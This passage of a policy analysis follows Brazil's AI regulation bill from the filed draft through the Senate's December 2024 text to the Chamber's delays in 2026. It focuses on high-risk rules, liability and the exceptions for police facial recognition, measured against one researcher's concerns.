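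This is the closest the bill comes to "move slow, prove no harm first", the rule Kremer had borrowed from Varon and Peña. The supplier must classify the system before anyone uses it, but the articles on the full assessment do not expressly require that assessment to be finished by then. Article 21 obliges a public body to discontinue a system if the body cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that the assessment finds. This strong rule would have been awkward for the Campina Grande pilot. But "discontinue" suggests that the system is already running, whereas Kremer wanted it kept off until it was shown to do no harm.

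She had also asked whether Brazilians want certain systems in the public sector at all. Article 21 requires public bodies to hold a consultation and a public hearing before using a high-risk system, and to disclose the data, the general logic and the test results. People could object to a system at that stage, but the article does not require the government to act on their objections, or require anyone to compare the system with a non-technological alternative, such as a clinic. Public bodies must also publish their preliminary risk classifications for every system, including low-risk ones, a requirement that would have made Coding Rights' 45 information requests largely unnecessary.

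The bill's rules on bias have the same limit. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for gaps and structural social prejudice and put together an inclusive team, which matches two of Kremer's concerns. They must also document their design decisions, but they still choose the system's goal, which is where she thought bias could first enter.

Article 27 makes suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for harm without proof of fault. For other systems, it presumes fault unless the company disproves it. This reverses the rule in the Chamber's Bill 21/2020 and means victims don't have to prove fault, a burden Kremer also thought they should not bear.

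### Facial recognition in public places

Unlike Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, the filed bill has no general exemption for public security in its opening articles. This fits Kremer's view that an AI law should do more than extend the LGPD.

Article 15 allows the police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual criminal case. It limits the purposes to prosecuting crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, finding victims or missing people, and catching someone in the act. An official must review the software's match before taking action against the person.

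No such federal law existed, so the article, read literally, would have stopped live police scanning nationwide until Congress passed one. That is much more than Kremer had asked for with her cautious "perhaps", but less than her campaign wanted, because a later law could allow the scanning again.

The conditions are also looser than they look. Simple theft carried a sentence of up to four years in 2023, so it met the two-year threshold. So did robbery and drug trafficking, the main grounds for the facial recognition arrests that researchers counted in 2019. The requirement for a judge's authorization is hard to reconcile with catching someone in the act, when there is no time to get it. The word "continuous" may mean that the conditions don't cover a single search of recorded footage, which would then only be classed as high-risk.

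Article 15 also does not cover private cameras or the identity checks for pensions and driving licences that Kremer had raised on behalf of trans people, although the rights to an explanation and to human review would help someone who failed such a check.

Another clause in Article 21 may work against her concerns. Public bodies must issue rules protecting people against discrimination before they use biometric systems, but they may not process data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allows it. The restriction is presumably meant to stop racial profiling, but an auditor cannot compare error rates for Black and white people without data on their race. The 2019 arrest figures already lacked some of this data, and a strict reading of the clause would make such gaps normal.

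### How European is it?

Tarcízio Silva objected that the draft followed the European model too closely for a country with Brazil's inequality. The draft's risk classes do largely follow that model. Article 17's entry on crime analysis is nearly a translation of the one in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and the three prohibitions in Article 14 also have counterparts there. In the interview, Kremer had made a related complaint about imported technology, but she was talking about software, not laws, and she had cited European calls for a ban with approval.

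The drafters, who included Mariana Valente, have a reasonable answer in the chapter on rights. The Brazilian draft gave affected people the right to an explanation and the right to contest a decision, neither of which was in the 2021 proposal. The draft's definition of indirect discrimination closely follows the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had brought into domestic law in January 2022.

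Silva's objection still applies when people try to use those rights. Challenging an algorithm takes time, some legal knowledge and often a lawyer, and the Brazilians these systems are most likely to harm tend to have the least of all three. Article 6 helps by allowing collective claims, so an organisation could sue over a pattern that no single applicant can see.

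## The changes before the December 2024 vote and the bill since then

No known statement by Kremer addresses the Senate's 2024 changes to the bill or the text it passed that December. The Chamber of Deputies held twelve public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Kremer was not among the seven guests introduced at the start of the 10 September hearing (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025). Bia Barbosa, whom CGI.br (2024) lists with Kremer among its third-sector members, was one of the seven, but she represented Reporters Without Borders. Kremer was also not among the eight speakers on 16 September, according to a summary by Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants. She may have spoken at one of the other hearings.

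### From the first rewrite to the vote

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, presented his first rewrite of the commission's draft in April 2024. On 18 June the committee's members took more time to study his report, and on 4 July he read out a revised version, according to Senado Federal (2024). An attempt to vote on the report failed, which Brasil de Fato blamed on lobbying by technology companies and CNI, the national confederation of industry, and on resistance from the right.

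Coalizão Direitos na Rede made a more detailed accusation in an open letter, saying that companies had introduced last-minute amendments and organised foreign trips and private events for the senators working on the bill. The trade news site Biometric Update reported the letter in July 2024. The coalition was campaigning for the bill, so this is one side's account. It also argued that minimum rules would not hold back innovation, the main point in dispute with industry.

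Gomes presented another version on 27 November, by which time senators had filed 149 amendments. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024) reports that the CTIA approved his text by a symbolic vote on 5 December. A symbolic vote doesn't record how each member voted. The approval followed a deal between the party groups, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), and the bill went to the full Senate under an urgent procedure.

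Senators were still filing amendments when the bill reached the floor on 10 December. The committee's text was amendment 199, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 3592* records amendment 244 on the day of the vote. The Senate's approval is good evidence that the deal held, but weaker evidence that senators agreed on the details.

### Social media, information and work

Earlier versions had put the algorithms that select and recommend content on large social media platforms on the high-risk list. Opposition senators objected, and Gomes removed the algorithms from the list as an important part of the deal. The text that passed leaves the regulation of online content to a separate law. At the Chamber's September hearing, Alexandre Amorim, who heads the state data-processing company Serpro, said this was appropriate but warned that waiting for such a law also creates uncertainty.

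After the change, a platform would no longer have to check in an impact assessment whether its algorithm regularly shows posts by Black users to fewer people, the kind of discrimination Kremer studies. The bill's general protection against discrimination would still apply, but someone outside the company would first have to find the pattern.

The Senate kept "information integrity" in the bill in a weaker role, as one of the law's founding principles. A principle can guide a court when a clause is unclear, but it doesn't require a company to do anything specific. João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, told the Chamber the term means that everyone should have access to reliable and accurate information. He said the Senate had chosen not to regulate disinformation in this bill, and he wanted the Chamber to keep it that way.

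Accounts differ on how the changes affected workers. A note published by SEESP, an engineers' union in São Paulo, said the November text improved the clauses on labour rights. Data Privacy Brasil backed the same text despite what it saw as losses for workers. The two accounts may have been based on comparisons with different earlier versions. Article 58 of the text that passed mostly sets aims for public authorities, such as training workers and reducing the harm from lost jobs.

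The high-risk list gives workers stronger protection because it covers software used to hire people, assess their performance or end their contracts. This could matter for the platform workers Kremer studies.

### Fewer rights outside the high-risk class

The commission's draft had given rights to people affected by any AI system. Under the Senate's text, everyone affected by AI keeps the right to know that they are dealing with it, the right to privacy and the right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. Only people affected by high-risk systems keep the rights to an explanation, to contest a decision and to human review.

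This answers the objection that broad rights would burden harmless systems. But it also lets a company refuse to explain a decision by replying that its system isn't high-risk. The person must first dispute the classification, probably without the information needed to do so.

The classification has also become less certain. Renan Gaya, a director at the federal ministry that manages public services, told the Chamber that the preliminary risk assessment required by the filed bill was now only good practice, and asked the Chamber to make it compulsory. A voluntary assessment is further from Kremer's "prove no harm first" position than the filed bill's mandatory one.

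The Senate also dropped the filed bill's special rule of liability without fault for high-risk systems. Victims would instead rely on consumer law or the Civil Code. A judge could shift the burden of proof to the company if the system's workings made it too hard for the victim to prove the case. That should help people harmed by opaque software, but only if they go to court.

### The biometric clause

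Article 13 of the Senate's text lists the prohibited uses of AI. They include remote biometric identification "in real time and in spaces accessible to the public", with exceptions for:

- a criminal investigation or trial, if a judge has given permission beforehand, there is reasonable evidence against a suspect, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one;
- a search for crime victims or missing people, or a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety;
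- catching someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- recapturing fugitives and enforcing arrest warrants and other restrictions that a court has ordered.

This is stricter on paper than the filed bill, which did not list such systems among its prohibited uses, but looser in practice. The filed bill allowed live police scanning only if Congress passed a specific federal law and a judge authorised the scanning in each case. The Senate's text requires no further law, and it requires a judge's prior permission only for investigations and trials.

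The exception for arrest warrants matters most. It limits whom police may look for, but not how many other people they may scan. A camera has to scan everyone who walks past to find one wanted person, and there are always warrants outstanding, so police could argue that the exception lets them run the cameras every day.

The clause does require the use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, and an official to review the software's match. A court could use the necessity test to stop a city from scanning every street to find a few minor offenders. But the exceptions don't cover how names get onto a watchlist or how accurate its photographs are, so Kremer's complaint about police databases still applies.

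Coalizão Direitos na Rede and Kremer's campaign, *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira*, wanted a full ban on facial recognition in public security. They feared cases like one that Biometric Update reported, in which police detained a man at a stadium in Sergipe in April 2024 after the software misidentified him. An official's review of the match is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it works only if the official is willing to overrule the software.

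Article 13 also bans systems that use people's personality or past behaviour to rate their risk of committing a crime. This would stop some predictive policing, but probably not CrimeRadar, because it did not rate individuals.

### The case for police use

Supporters of the cameras argue that a police officer can't remember thousands of faces, while software can compare everyone at a large event with a list of wanted people. A court has already ordered the arrest of anyone with an outstanding warrant, so in their view the camera only helps the police carry out a judge's decision, and the officer on the spot still decides whether to act.

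They can also point to results. In June and July 2026, facial recognition helped police arrest 53 people at the São João festival in Campina Grande, according to PB Agora's *Reconhecimento facial por IA ajudou a prender 53 pessoas* (2026). Gullino (2026) reports in *Ferramenta de IA ajuda polícias do Paraná a resolver 3 mil casos* that an AI camera tool helped police in Paraná solve 3,000 cases, with the final decision left to an officer. The Paraná figure is weaker support for facial recognition in particular, since cameras can also help find suspects by reading number plates.

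If the people arrested at the festival were dangerous fugitives, the benefit is real, and opponents of the cameras should accept that. But a count of arrests leaves out the false alarms. Here is an invented example. Half a million people pass the cameras, and 60 of them are wanted. The software spots 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others:

- Correct alerts: 60 × 90% = 54
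- False alerts: about 500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50

The police could announce 54 arrests even though almost half of the alerts would have pointed to the wrong person. Judging a real system would require knowing how many alerts there were, how many were wrong, what the people arrested were wanted for, and how many of them the police would have found anyway.

### "Too restrictive"

In the Chamber the bill went to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. On 26 November 2025 he said the Senate's text was "too restrictive" on facial recognition and that restricting the technology would affect essential sectors such as public security.

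Rights groups replied in December with a statement from the coalition and the campaign, published as Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). They made almost the opposite complaint, that the Senate's exceptions already cover every current use of facial recognition in Brazilian policing and criminal prosecution. If they are right, the clause would seem to stop no existing police work. Ribeiro could still object to its conditions, such as requiring a judge's permission in investigations, or want room for future uses.

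The groups also saw a "regulatory vacuum" in the exceptions, because none of the bill's governance rules apply to them. On that reading, a police force scanning a crowd under an exception would not need the impact assessment required of a company that uses software to sort job applications. The more dangerous use would have fewer duties, although risk-based regulation is meant to give it more.

Their evidence included several mistaken identifications. In April 2025, police held an 80-year-old man for ten hours after Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera system, misidentified him as a wanted rapist from a camera in a public health clinic. At an event in Sergipe in 2024, facial recognition misidentified the same woman twice. These cases show that errors can be serious, but they don't establish how often errors happen.

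The groups also objected to the cost. They put spending on Bahia's system at R$600 million since 2019, and said that in Goiás, newly opened companies with no expertise had won contracts worth millions, usually without competitive bidding.

They also argued that the LGPD doesn't leave police free to use personal data as they like, because its principles, including purpose and necessity, still apply despite its exemption for public security. They cited a 2023 technical note in which the data protection authority, the ANPD, had taken the same view. These principles narrow the gap in the law but don't close it, since they give police much less guidance than a rule about cameras would.

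The statement was more moderate than the campaign's call for a full ban. It asked Ribeiro to add controls and limits, and said any public policy based on facial recognition should first go through an impact assessment, independent studies and public consultation. This resembles Kremer's "prove no harm first" position, but the campaign and the coalition signed as organisations, and the statement doesn't name her.

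Civil society groups had trouble finding out what Ribeiro planned to change. On 10 December 2025 the coalition asked him to release his text and allow time to study it, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025).

### Other pressure on the text

Companies' objections became clearer at the September hearing, where Jonathan Goudinho of IBM said that terms such as "harmful potential" and "reversibility" were too elastic and suggested scales for the gravity or probability of harm. Kremer had also asked for attention to gravity, but she wanted the law to give more weight to the worst harms, while Goudinho wanted companies to know in advance which rules applied to them. A good scale could serve both purposes, but one that let a low probability cancel out a grave harm would not serve hers.

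Goudinho also objected that the developer of a general language model can't assess every later use. A shop and a hospital might build on the same model, and only the hospital's use would be high-risk. He thought the developer should give the hospital the information it needed for its own assessment. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms companies, went further and asked for the law to exempt the whole sector. He argued that managing a network doesn't affect anyone's fundamental rights.

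The government made some of the requests that were most important for people who depend on public services. Gaya said that 42 public bodies were using 117 AI systems, but only eight of those bodies had guidelines for AI. He proposed that a system controlling access to essential services count as high-risk only if it was highly autonomous and was the deciding factor in a decision that could restrict someone's rights.

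Horus, the system for predicting teenage pregnancy, could fall outside this definition because it only flagged girls to officials. Unless it was high-risk for some other reason, the girls would then have no right under the bill to an explanation or a human review. But Gaya also proposed tightening the bill by requiring private companies, as well as public bodies, to shut down high-risk systems whose risks they could not reduce.

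Ribeiro agreed at the hearing that the definitions needed to be more precise, and suggested calling the prohibited class "unacceptable risk" instead of "excessive risk". Renaming the class would not change the rules for the cameras unless he also changed the exceptions.

### Delay in the Chamber

Ribeiro and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had agreed on a 19 May 2026 deadline for the final report and a vote on 27 May, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). They missed both dates. The firm blames political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive clauses and the election calendar.

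On 9 June Motta was still waiting for an agreement with the Senate, because any changes by the Chamber must go back there. He also said the report was unfinished and other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

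The government had further complicated matters in December 2025 by proposing a separate bill to set up the national system for overseeing AI and put the ANPD in charge of coordinating it. It probably didn't leave this to the Senate's text because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal executive bodies or give them new duties.

Meanwhile, some regulators have made their own rules. The Federal Council of Medicine requires doctors to keep the final say over diagnoses and treatment, and the telecoms regulator has made non-discrimination a binding principle for companies that use AI. These rules give patients and phone customers some protection while the bill is pending, but they don't protect people misidentified by police cameras.

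TozziniFreire reported on 21 August 2026 that the special committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and that no vote had been scheduled. No later news of progress was found, so the bill was probably still pending in early December. On 3 December the Chamber passed a different technology bill, on competition, that would stop large platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*).

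The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a special committee is dissolved. If Ribeiro's committee hasn't finished by then, the new Chamber will have to decide who takes over the text, including the clause on police cameras.
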